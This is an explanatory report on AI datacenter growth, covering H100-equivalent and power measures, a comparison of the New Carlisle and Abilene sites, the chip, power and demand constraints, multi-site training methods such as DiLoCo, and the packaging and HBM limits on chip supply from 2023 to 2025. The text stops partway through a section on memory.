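# Chip supply, demand for compute and the growth of AI datacenters

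## What is an AI datacenter, and how is its size measured?

An AI datacenter is a building, or a group of nearby buildings, full of chips made for the arithmetic of AI models, along with the power, cooling and networking they need. Companies use these sites to create AI models and run them for customers. The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of such sites from satellite images and permits. It puts the largest one it knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1,246 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment at the end of November 2026. By comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

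For several years, companies building AI datacenters could not buy as many chips as they wanted. Many observers expected that as chip supply and demand for computing grew, there would be more large datacenters, each with more computing capacity. Checking this requires distinguishing power from computing capacity, because a site that has more megawatts than another can still have less computing capacity.

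### What the chips do

Most of the work in a modern AI model is multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do this very fast. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes Google's accelerator, the TPU, as basically a core for matrix multiplication attached to a stack of fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The chip copies pieces of the matrices from HBM into a small store beside the core, multiplies them, and copies the result back. It loads the next piece while the core multiplies the current one. If HBM delivers data too slowly, even a fast core sits idle.

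Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) do the same job with a different internal layout. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), written for members of the US Congress, distinguishes a GPU from an ordinary computer processor by its ability to perform many calculations at the same time. Amazon makes a third family of accelerators, called Trainium.

Training is the process by which a model learns from data. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and calculates that a 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to do them. A single Nvidia H100, the field's standard unit, has a peak rate of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 8-bit number format common in training, and would need about 8,000 years. A hundred thousand H100s, roughly what xAI used, would need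 a month at their peak rate, though in practice they never all run at that rate the whole time.

Those chips have to share results as they work. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that each GPU processes a slice of the training data and sends its results to all the others, and then they all update the model at the same time. One slow connection holds up all the other chips. Moving data between chips is also much slower than moving it within one. A TPU v5p reads its own HBM about 25 times faster than it can exchange data with a neighboring chip along one axis of the network, and the datacenter's general network is slower still. Builders therefore pack the chips close together. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two meters tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in a datacenter without AI chips. Air doesn't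 remove that much heat well enough, so liquid coolant has to run over the chips.

Inference is the use of a trained model to do a task, such as answering a question. A single answer takes far less arithmetic than training, but a large model usually still needs several chips because it doesn't fit in one chip's memory. A model with 200 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) at two bytes each takes up 400 gigabytes, while a TPU v5p holds 96. How To Scale Your Model describes such a model split across 32 older TPUs. Each chip holds 12.5 gigabytes of the parameters and needs about 10 milliseconds to read them from its HBM. The chips have to read all the parameters for every step of the text the model produces, so each step takes at least that long. Spreading the model over more chips reduces this minimum time. Serving millions of people takes many such groups of chips, each with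 its own copy of the model.

Training and inference have become harder to tell apart. Training used to be one long job, but according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), it now includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the generation of synthetic data. In reinforcement learning and data generation, the model spends much of its time producing output, which is effectively inference. The same datacenter can often be used for either training or inference, and its size does not indicate which it is doing.

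### Datacenters, campuses and clusters

Epoch AI defines an AI datacenter as any collection of nearby buildings that run AI hardware and share a hardware owner or facility operator. There is no hard limit on distance, but the rule of thumb is less than 10 kilometers. The 18 operating buildings that Amazon has built for the AI company Anthropic near New Carlisle, Indiana, therefore count as one datacenter, which will grow when Amazon finishes another building there. The definition doesn't require the buildings to share a network.

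A cluster is a set of chips networked so that they can work on one job. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the datacenter industry, uses the term for hardware with high-bandwidth connections inside a datacenter, and notes that one datacenter may host several clusters. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) uses "GPU cluster" more loosely, for any large group of accelerators on one continuous campus, and reserves "AI supercomputer" for those with fast links between the chips.

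The distinction matters because the largest datacenter may not be the largest cluster. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists its users as SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor. Its chips also arrived in batches, which the owner's stock-market filing describes as a first cluster of about 110,000 processors, a second of 110,000, and then at least 220,000 more. The site's total therefore doesn't show how much capacity is behind any one model.

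A cluster can also span more than one datacenter. Microsoft has connected its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin with dedicated fiber-optic cable so that they can train one model together, and says it built them so far apart because of the availability of land and power. Its announcement describes the design but doesn't name a model trained across both sites. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* that Project Rainier, the Amazon project that includes New Carlisle, had a million Trainium2 chips across three states in October 2025, with only about half of them in Indiana.

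### Chips, H100-equivalents and watts

Counting chips is the most obvious way to measure a datacenter's size, and the easiest to get wrong. Even the word "chip" is ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 is a "superchip" that contains two B200 GPUs, but according to Epoch AI, people in the industry who speak of 50,000 GB200s usually mean 50,000 GPUs. The bigger problem is that chips differ greatly in speed. In October 2025, Amazon's head of cloud computing said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running at New Carlisle. Together, those chips had only about as much computing power as 300,000 H100s.

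Hence the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the peak operations per second of each, in 8-bit format, and divides by the same figure for one H100:

H100e = (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip) ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is half the number on Nvidia's data sheet, because that number assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a matrix and that most training does not use. A datacenter's "compute" means this peak capacity, the most its chips could do. The measure suits training better than inference. Inference often uses smaller number formats and depends heavily on memory speed, which the formula leaves out, so two sites with equal H100e may serve users at quite different speeds.

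Companies seldom publish what they have installed, so outsiders often start from electricity. IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment: the accelerators, the servers around them, the storage and the network. Facility power adds cooling, losses in power conversion and other overhead. The ratio between them is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

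Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the few companies, such as Google and Amazon, that run datacenters on the largest scale) and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence for a site. Published PUE figures are usually lower because they are averages over a period, and cooling needs the most power on hot summer days. Google's average for 2025 was 1.09. AI datacenters typically draw 60–80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

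A headline figure in gigawatts can mean IT power or facility power, which is considerably larger. Crusoe, the developer of the Stargate site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, planned a campus of 1.2 gigawatts. Epoch AI compared six sources on the power of each of the campus's eight buildings. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW of facility power per building. The total is about 1,180 MW, in line with Crusoe's figure, and the computing equipment uses 824 MW of that.

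### Why New Carlisle and Abilene change places

New Carlisle ranks second in the world by IT power and Abilene third in Epoch AI's data of 30 November 2026, but they swap places when ranked by compute. The chip types come from Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the other figures and, for New Carlisle, the default PUE of 1.2.

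| | New Carlisle | Stargate Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner and user | Amazon, Anthropic | Oracle, OpenAI |
| Main accelerators | Trainium2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 |
| IT power | 1,037 MW | 824 MW |
| Compute | 818,000 H100e | 1,019,000 H100e |
| IT power per H100e | about 1,270 W | about 810 W |
| Facility power | about 1,240 MW | about 1,180 MW |

The fifth row shows why the two datacenters swap places. New Carlisle has 1,037 million watts for 818,000 H100e, or about 1,270 watts each, compared with about 810 at Abilene. New Carlisle has 26% more power than Abilene but needs 57% more for each unit of compute, so it has a fifth less compute.

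For comparison, Pilz and Heim give a power figure of 10.2 kilowatts for Nvidia's own server with eight H100s, or 1,275 watts per chip, not counting most of the storage and networking. Amazon's site thus does about as much computing per watt as an H100 server did in 2023, while Abilene, which has newer Nvidia chips, does a good deal more.

Counting chips would make the contrast even greater. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists 302,400 B300s at Abilene on 1 November 2026, and the B200s in the first two buildings bring the total to roughly 400,000. If Trainium2 chips filled New Carlisle at the October 2025 ratio, the site already had over 1.1 million of them in March 2026, which is nearly three times as many chips as Abilene but less compute.

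Epoch AI estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, and New Carlisle's lead over Abilene in power is smaller than that. The figures are least certain for the newest buildings. Oracle confirmed in September 2026 that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, with 618 MW, but Epoch AI extrapolated the date for the last two from the pace of earlier ones. New Carlisle's last two buildings count as operational because of a rule of thumb about how long ago their roofs were finished. Without the last two buildings at each site, New Carlisle has 910 MW and 686,000 H100e, and Abilene has 618 MW and 764,000 H100e, so New Carlisle still leads in power and Abilene in computing capacity. The difference in watts per H100e comes mostly from the type of chip, which is known with much more certainty than the state of a building in satellite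 images.

Power is still a useful measure. Facility power is what matters most to a utility that has to supply the site, and the two sites are nearly level on that measure. Pilz and Heim called megawatts one of the most useful proxies for computing capacity because companies hardly ever publish the performance of their hardware. But they warned that each generation of chips does more with the same energy, so a trend in megawatts will tend to understate the growth in compute. At New Carlisle, for example, Epoch AI expects the next 14 buildings in early 2028, with Trainium3 chips. They should need about 960 watts per H100e, a quarter less than the site needs now.

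### What observers expected in 2023 and 2024

The idea that chip supply was limiting datacenter growth is a few years old, and the statements of it below describe the market at that time, not the present one.

In July 2023, when a typical new datacenter had a capacity of about 20 MW, enough for some 16,000 H100s, Pilz and Heim considered what would limit the industry if AI turned out to be as transformative as the industrial revolution and demand grew accordingly. They thought computer hardware would "likely be the most severe bottleneck", because the semiconductor supply chain is so complex, and noted that Nvidia was already struggling to keep up with orders. They labeled this part of their survey as more speculative than the rest, and they did not analyze chip manufacturing themselves. They saw other obstacles too. Ireland, Singapore, Amsterdam and Virginia had already run short of power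 for new projects, and Pilz and Heim doubted that datacenter capacity could grow by more than 40% a year even if demand rose very rapidly. They thought a shortage of chips might keep growth below even that rate.

Bengio's interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (May 2024), which 75 experts helped to write, described the production of datacenter GPUs as a bottleneck of "the past few years" and added that output of the most advanced ones was "picking up substantially". It cautioned that supply chains might still fail to keep up with demand, since a new chip factory takes three to five years to build. It also listed energy and training data as possible barriers.

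The same report contains what may be the best argument for watching chip supply closely. The compute used to train leading models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, while the computing that a GPU delivered for its price or its energy had improved by only about 30% a year, plus some one-off gains. Most of the growth had therefore come from using more GPUs. Neither document predicted that a better supply of chips would bring both more datacenters and larger ones. That doesn't follow from supply alone, since companies could in principle put all their new chips into a few giant sites or spread them over many small ones.

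## Why would more chips and more demand lead to both more and larger datacenters?

An accelerator adds nothing to the world's computing capacity while it sits in a warehouse. A company has to put it in a building with power and cooling, and customers have to want the computing enough to pay for it. That puts three limits on how much compute companies can install in a given period:

installed compute = the smallest of (chips delivered, powered buildings ready for chips, compute wanted at the going price)

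All three amounts are in H100e. The amount for buildings is the new IT power divided by the watts each H100e needs. The smallest of the three limits the total, so the total grows only if that amount rises. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* similarly looked at chip packaging and power as separate limits on the size of future training runs.

### An example with numbers

Suppose chipmakers deliver 500,000 H100e in a year and new buildings provide 1,000 MW of IT power. At 1,250 W per H100e, close to New Carlisle's figure, the buildings can power 800,000. Buyers have $24 billion to spend, so at $20,000 per installed H100e they want 1.2 million. The table shows what happens when one or two of these invented numbers change.

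| Change from the starting case | Chips delivered | Room in powered buildings | Wanted at $20,000 | Installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500,000 | 800,000 | 1,200,000 | 500,000 |
| 40% more chips | 700,000 | 800,000 | 1,200,000 | 700,000 |
| Twice as many chips | 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 1,200,000 | 800,000 |
| Twice as many chips, at 800 W per H100e | 1,000,000 | 1,250,000 | 1,200,000 | 1,000,000 |
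| Twice the demand, no more chips | 500,000 | 800,000 | 2,400,000 | 500,000 |

If companies receive 40% more chips, they install 40% more compute. If deliveries double to 1 million H100e, installed compute rises by only 60%, because the datacenters have enough power for 800,000 and the other 200,000 go into storage. Further deliveries add no compute unless the chips are more efficient. At 800 W per H100e, about the figure for Abilene, the same 1,000 MW can power 1.25 million H100e, so companies can install all 1 million.

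Extra demand, by contrast, raises the price when the supply of chips is fixed. If buyers have $24 billion to spend and only 500,000 H100e are on sale, they bid the price up to $48,000 per H100e. If their budget doubles, the price doubles to $96,000 and they still get 500,000. A chipmaker may instead keep its list price and let customers queue, in which case the shortage leads to longer waits.

The premium goes to whoever owns the scarce input, which is the chipmaker while chips are short. In the third row, buyers still pay $30,000 for each installed H100e, but some chips are left over, so most of the premium moves to the owners of powered buildings.

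High prices eventually increase total compute because they fund new chip factories, datacenters and power lines, but these take very different amounts of time to build. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives typical times of 18 to 36 months for a datacenter and 5 to 10 years for work on the power grid. A new chip factory takes three to five years, according to Bengio's 2024 report. A jump in demand therefore mostly raises prices at first and adds compute later. If demand keeps growing, a chip shortage can also turn into a power shortage, because chip production expands faster than the grid.

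Demand can also be the smallest of the three. If buyers had only $8 billion and sellers couldn't charge less than $20,000 per H100e, companies would install 400,000 H100e and leave chips and space unused. So expecting more chips to lead to more datacenters assumes that buyers want more compute than they can get.

### How to tell which constraint binds

When chips are scarce, their prices rise or deliveries take longer, and powered halls stand empty. When power is scarce, chips pile up in storage and rents for powered space rise, even as chip deliveries get faster. When demand is the limit, the price of renting compute falls and installed chips sit idle. Song and colleagues report cases in which companies finished a datacenter but couldn't connect it to the grid, which suggests that power was the constraint there.

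None of these signs is conclusive. Customers who fear a shortage may order more chips than they need, which lengthens the queue even if real demand hasn't changed. An idle building also looks much the same in a satellite image whether it lacks chips or an electrical transformer.

The constraint can also differ between companies. Suppose one company has chips for 300,000 H100e and powered space for 500,000, while another has chips for 400,000 and space for 200,000. Together they have chips and powered space for 700,000 H100e, but they can install only 500,000 unless one rents from the other. One chief executive could accurately report a shortage of chips while the other reports a shortage of power. Deals between competitors help close such gaps. For example, Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a datacenter that belongs to its competitor SpaceXAI.

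### New sites or bigger ones

Once companies have installed more compute, two identities describe where it can be:

total compute = number of sites × average compute per site

compute per site = IT power × compute per watt

Total compute equals the number of datacenters times the average compute per datacenter, and a datacenter's compute equals its power times its compute per watt. These equations are true by definition, so they can't explain why anything grows, but they rule out some combinations of growth rates. If total compute doubles while the number of datacenters grows by 40%, the average compute per datacenter has to grow by about 43%. Companies can add compute by opening datacenters, bringing more power to the ones they have, or installing chips that do more computation per watt.

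More efficient chips increase a site's compute without any new power. If New Carlisle had chips as efficient as Abilene's, its current power would support about 1.28 million H100e instead of 818,000, provided the buildings could cool the new racks. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled data on 500 systems and found that compute per watt in the leading ones improved by a factor of 1.34 a year from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, a company that replaced all the chips at a site after four years would get 3.2 times as much compute from the same power.

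In the same systems, power doubled each year. Multiplying that by the 1.34 times yearly growth in energy efficiency gives growth in compute of about 2.7 times a year. This is slightly above the 2.5 that Pilz and colleagues measured directly, presumably because they fitted each trend separately. They also found that the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6 times a year, so more chips alone would have produced much slower growth in compute.

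Enlarging sites also increases the number of large datacenters, because a site counts as large once it reaches some minimum size. Epoch AI estimates that Google's site in Omaha grew from 65,000 H100e in October 2025 to 140,000 in May 2026. If the minimum is 100,000, that growth adds one large datacenter, although Google opened no new location. Over roughly the same months, Amazon's Ridgeland site grew from zero to 170,000 H100e, and Meta's Prometheus site from 92,000 to 760,000.

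A company deciding where to put its next 100 MW compares the cost of expanding an existing site with the cost of building a new one, including the cost of any delay. Expanding is usually cheaper until local power becomes expensive or slow to get, and then the company looks elsewhere. A company that grows enough will therefore end up with both larger sites and more of them. If expanding were always cheaper, all growth would go into a few giant campuses, and if each site could get only a small block of power, growth would mean more sites of the same size.

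### Reasons to concentrate

Some costs, such as the permit application, the access road and a minimum team of operators, are nearly the same for a small site as for a large one. Epoch AI suggested in November 2025 that one 5 GW datacenter might be cheaper than five 1 GW datacenters because the owner would need approval in only one place, but it didn't estimate the saving.

The savings from spreading fixed costs over a larger site shrink quickly as the site grows. If opening a site cost a fixed $200 million, a figure invented for illustration, that would be $2 million per MW at 100 MW, $0.2 million at 1,000 MW and $0.04 million at 5,000 MW. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) estimates that building a datacenter costs about $12 million per MW of IT capacity. Growing from 100 to 1,000 MW would thus save a substantial $1.8 million per MW, while growing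 from 1,000 to 5,000 MW would save only $0.16 million, little more than 1% of the building cost. Fixed costs of this size could explain why companies build hundreds of megawatts at one site, but not why they would want to build five gigawatts there.

Lower cooling overhead is a weaker argument for larger datacenters than it may seem, because the PUE values that Epoch AI assumes depend on the type of company, not the size of the site. Sharing one grid connection also saves some work, but large connections are harder to get. Epoch AI reports that US requests for connections of 200 MW or more take more than 55 months to process.

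The main technical reason to concentrate chips in one place is that chips in a training run have to exchange data quickly. Microsoft built its Fairwater datacenters with two stories to shorten the cables between racks, which can sit above one another as well as side by side. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how delays grow with distance in Meta's clusters. Compared with the delay between two GPUs in the same rack, the delay is 7 times as long between nearby racks, 15 times as long between different zones of a building, and 30 times as long between buildings.

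### Reasons to spread out

Power is the strongest reason to use several locations, because a grid seldom has several gigawatts to spare in one place. When Epoch AI looked for underused gas power plants in the United States, the largest block of spare capacity it found was about 800 MW, at Rock Springs in Maryland. Utilities may also prefer several smaller contracts in different regions, because if an AI company went bankrupt, a utility could find new customers for 300 MW more easily than for 3,000 MW.

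Datacenters that run chatbots don't need to be close to users. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model needs on the order of 10 seconds to write 1,000 words. Self-driving cars and AI-driven video games may need shorter delays.

A storm or grid failure can take a whole campus offline, so it is safer to have at least a few sites. Government policy can also spread datacenters out. Some countries want AI computing inside their own borders, and others have little spare grid capacity for it. Grid operators in Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands had stopped taking new connection applications by the time Song and colleagues submitted their paper.

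How large datacenters need to be also depends on whether the demand is for inference or training. The groups of chips that serve users don't have to be near each other, so if most new demand is for inference, companies can put the chips wherever they find power. Training is harder to split, so much of the case for giant sites depends on whether one training run can span several sites.

### What distant sites have to exchange

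Developers divide a training run in several ways at once. In tensor parallelism, chips split each matrix multiplication and exchange results within every layer, which requires the fastest links available. In pipeline parallelism, different chips handle different layers and pass intermediate results to the chips handling the next layers. In data parallelism, each group of chips has a complete copy of the model and processes part of each batch of training data.

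Data parallelism is the easiest form of parallelism to stretch over long distances because the groups of chips communicate only once per batch. Each group computes a gradient, which has one number for each parameter, indicating how to change that parameter. The groups add their gradients together, make the same update to their copies of the model, and start the next batch. The amount of data they exchange depends on the size of the model, not on how much text they processed.

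Meta already works this way between neighboring buildings. Salpekar and colleagues explain that each copy of the model takes up thousands of GPUs, all in one building, and that only gradients travel between buildings. Using several copies also helps with breakdowns. At 100,000 GPUs, they estimate a failure every 18 minutes, and restarting the whole job takes up to 10 minutes. Their method restarts only the copy with the broken GPU while the others continue, which raises the share of time spent training from 44% to 80%.

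Google has used data parallelism across datacenters for longer. *Gemini*, its report on the first Gemini model, describes training the largest version on groups of 4,096 chips in several datacenters. Google's *Gemini 2.5* report describes the same approach with groups of 8,960 chips. Epoch AI describes the buildings used for Gemini 2.5 as near each other. For the first Gemini, Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that neither the number of sites nor the distance between them is known.

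### Could one run span a third of a continent?

In October 2025, Epoch AI analyzed a far larger hypothetical case, a 10 GW training run split across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be beside an existing gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of fiber would link the sites. The model would have 72 trillion parameters and take 100 times as much compute to train as Grok 4. Epoch AI assumed that the whole run was pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns from a large body of data, because that phase is the hardest to split.

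The time for each exchange has two parts:

exchange time = length of network × 5 microseconds per km + size of gradient ÷ bandwidth

The first part is the travel time of light in fiber, 24 milliseconds. The second is the time it takes to send 72 trillion numbers. At two bytes each, they make about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits, which take about 190 milliseconds to send at 6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second. The total is roughly 0.22 seconds, while processing a batch takes 4.8 seconds. Even if the chips did nothing during each exchange, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer.

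A link that fast would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost only about $410 million. The datacenter buildings would cost about $90 billion and the server racks another $150 billion.

The result depends heavily on batch size. The figure of 4.8 seconds is for a batch of 1.1 billion tokens (pieces of text), a size Epoch AI extrapolated from experiments on the point at which larger batches stop helping much. The largest batch used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 had 63 million tokens. If batches couldn't grow beyond that, each would take under 0.3 seconds at the same overall speed, and an exchange of 0.22 seconds would nearly double the length of the run. More bandwidth would shorten the exchange, but it can't reduce the 24 milliseconds that light needs to travel the distance.

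Epoch AI cites a May 2025 Nvidia test that trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two datacenters 1,000 km apart. Microsoft's linked Fairwater sites are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* (2025), so a signal takes at least 6 milliseconds each way. Microsoft says it has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber for its AI network. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Transformer that Microsoft had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion. That is about 25 times Epoch AI's estimate, but Microsoft's network covers much more of the country.

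### Exchanging data less often

Another approach is to let each site train alone for longer. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model for H steps, then sends the difference between its old and new parameters. The system averages these differences and uses the result to update a shared model. Total traffic falls by a factor of H. A later version divides the model into pieces and sends one piece at a time, so the traffic doesn't arrive in bursts.

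*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest version, in which sites also no longer have to wait for each other. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived, and a slow or broken site catches up later. In a simulation with a 5-billion-parameter model, eight datacenters and one-second steps, ordinary data parallelism needed 198 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3 gigabits per second, or 0.84 if it rounded the numbers it sent to four bits.

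*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was about as fast as in one datacenter. Ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than 10 times slower, but Douillard and colleagues call that comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth in advance.

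Models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo seem to lose little quality. At 9 billion parameters, they averaged 68.0 on text tests, compared with 67.8 for ordinary training, and 55.3 on image tests, compared with 56.2. Using 16 separate groups of chips instead of 8 made a small model slightly worse. The experiments used on the order of a thousand real chips, and the largest model was 6,000 times smaller than the one in Epoch AI's example. They are therefore good evidence that the method works, but weak evidence of how well it would work for frontier models.

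Douillard also reports that different generations of Google's TPUs can work on the same training run, whereas ordinary training works best on identical chips. That would let a company combine an older site with a new one.

Other recent work is more cautious. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) concludes from simulations that delays over tens to hundreds of kilometers can significantly reduce the share of time GPUs spend on useful work. This need not contradict Epoch AI's result, since a few milliseconds matter much more if a step takes a tenth of a second than if it takes five seconds. *GeoPipe* (2025), which describes a test with 64 Ascend chips in three datacenters, calls dedicated high-bandwidth networks too expensive to be practical. That may well be true for an operator with a few thousand chips, since Epoch AI's network looks cheap only in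 comparison with $240 billion worth of datacenters.

*Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (Shah and Blier, August 2026) proposes hardware that would copy and add up data inside the network, so that less of it passes through each site's connection. Shah and Blier still treat training in one place as the standard to aim for. They work for the DoubleZero Foundation and used its network as their model, so they have an interest in long-distance training and no obvious reason to exaggerate its problems.

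### How much this weakens the case for one giant site

Multi-site training removes most of the technical need for a gigawatt in one place, because only the chips running a single copy of the model have to be at the same site. Even if one copy takes 8,000 H100s, at about 1,275 W each they need only around 10 MW.

The remaining reasons to train at a single site are mostly convenience and risk. Epoch AI points out that long-distance links add ways for a training run to fail and complicate the software for saving and scheduling work, and that laying fiber across state lines takes many permits. A single site is also safer if training techniques change, because it can run any method that works across several sites, as well as some that don't. Cloud providers' scheduling software usually keeps each training job within one region, according to *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel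 Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026).

Epoch AI expects companies to get as much power as they can at one site before they split a training run across several. In November 2025 it thought training at a single site would probably remain the norm for another two years, though this was far from certain. For clusters above 10 GW, it expects companies to use several sites, each with a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts. A 10 GW cluster could consist of anything from 5 sites of 2 GW to 20 sites of 500 MW, and even a 500 MW site would have 25 times the power of a typical new datacenter in 2023.

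## What limited the supply of AI chips from 2023 to 2025?

From 2023 to 2025, high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor were the main limits on the supply of AI chips. Packaging was the tighter limit until early 2025, and memory was the tighter limit after that. Chip designers could usually get more silicon for the processor itself. Production still grew very fast, and the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025.

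### How an accelerator is made

An AI accelerator contains one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them. Different factories make these parts, and another plant joins them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that output grows only as fast as the slowest step.

Production starts with the logic. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an introduction from the AI policy think tank IAPS, a factory prints patterns onto a 300 mm silicon wafer, layer by layer, in hundreds of steps. Another facility usually cuts the wafer into dies. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) has about 90% of the world's capacity for the advanced wafers that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships. Adding wafer capacity is slow because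 a new chip factory takes years to build and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns.

HBM is a stack of ordinary memory dies with wires running vertically through the silicon. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. The stacks have to be ready before packaging begins, at least eight weeks before shipment. New memory factories take years too, but stacking the dies is also difficult in itself, and a company that falls behind can stay behind for a long time. According to *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023), SK Hynix started producing HBM3, the generation in most H100s, in June 2022 and still had over 95% of the market a year later. Samsung expected to start shipping HBM3 in the second half of 2023, and Micron still couldn't reliably make the best grade of the previous generation.

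About eight weeks before shipment, TSMC puts the parts together in a process called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, or CoWoS. It mounts the logic and the HBM side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring, then attaches the interposer to a base that connects to the circuit board. Ordinary packaging can't fit enough short connections between logic and memory. TSMC has nearly all the CoWoS capacity, although Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up* notes that a few outside firms, such as SPIL, have licensed one version of the process.

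A packaging plant needs clean rooms and specialized machines, and the building comes first. In June 2023, TSMC opened a site with space for perhaps a million wafers a year across all its advanced packaging methods, but Patel and colleagues noted that the site had far too few machines to process that many.

Packaging failures are also expensive, because the manufacturer can't recover the logic or memory from a failed package. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that each B200 contains $2,900 of HBM, $1,100 of packaging and $900 of logic. It estimates that failed packages add about $1,000 per working chip, with a range of $420 to $1,700.

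### The H100 shortage of 2023

In July 2023, Patel and colleagues reported that Nvidia's H100 would be sold out until the first quarter of 2024. They wrote that OpenAI didn't have enough GPUs to release models that could handle images or longer texts.

Logic wafers were not in short supply. Sales of PCs and smartphones were weak, and TSMC was using less than 70% of its capacity for the process family behind the H100. Nvidia ordered wafers well before it needed them, and TSMC stored them almost finished until it had room to package them. This stockpile is direct evidence that packaging limited the supply of chips.

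Patel and colleagues considered HBM scarce as well, but called CoWoS "the real bottleneck". They said both were in short supply because AI already accounted for most of the demand. When phone sales fall, a chip factory has spare capacity for AI chips. CoWoS and HBM had no comparable market to take capacity from, so AI companies had used up the spare capacity by the first quarter of 2023.

TSMC doesn't seem to have expected the surge. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that a customer had phoned within the previous two days to ask for a big increase in CoWoS capacity. Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Nvidia GPUs Consume Lion's Share of TSMC's CoWoS Capacity* cited a report that TSMC planned to go from 8,000 wafers a month to 11,000 by the end of 2023 and about 20,000 by the end of 2024. It ended up well ahead of that plan. Epoch AI uses these figures, which come from industry analysts because TSMC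 doesn't publish its capacity:

| End of year | CoWoS capacity, wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |

### Packaging at its tightest, late 2024 to early 2025

CoWoS capacity more than doubled in 2024 but still didn't meet demand. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) used 98% of the available capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025.

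Nvidia's move from Hopper chips, such as the H100, to Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, helped limit supply. An H100 has a single large logic die. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) found two dies in a B200, each close to the largest size a lithography machine can print, with eight stacks of HBM. Fewer packages of that size fit on a wafer than H100 packages.

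The larger package also required a new process, which TSMC had to learn while expanding its packaging lines. The original version, CoWoS-S, uses a single silicon interposer only 100 microns thick, which is more likely to crack as it gets larger. Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, in which small silicon bridges connect the dies and an organic material replaces most of the interposer. I-Connect007's *Demand for NVIDIA’s Blackwell Platform Expected to Boost TSMC’s CoWoS Total Capacity* predicted in 2024 that testing the new process would delay large volumes until the end of that year or early 2025. Many of the first packages failed, until a change to one of the production masks fixed most of the problem in late 2024.

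As capacity kept growing, the four designers' share fell to 83% in the second quarter of 2025 and stayed between 83% and 86% for the rest of the year. The shortage eased unevenly, as stocks of chips or parts made with CoWoS-S built up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L remained in short supply.

### Memory becomes the limit in 2025

Newer accelerators need far more memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, the H200 has 141, the B200 has 192 and the B300 has 288. Replacing each H100 with one B300 would therefore take 3.6 times as much HBM.

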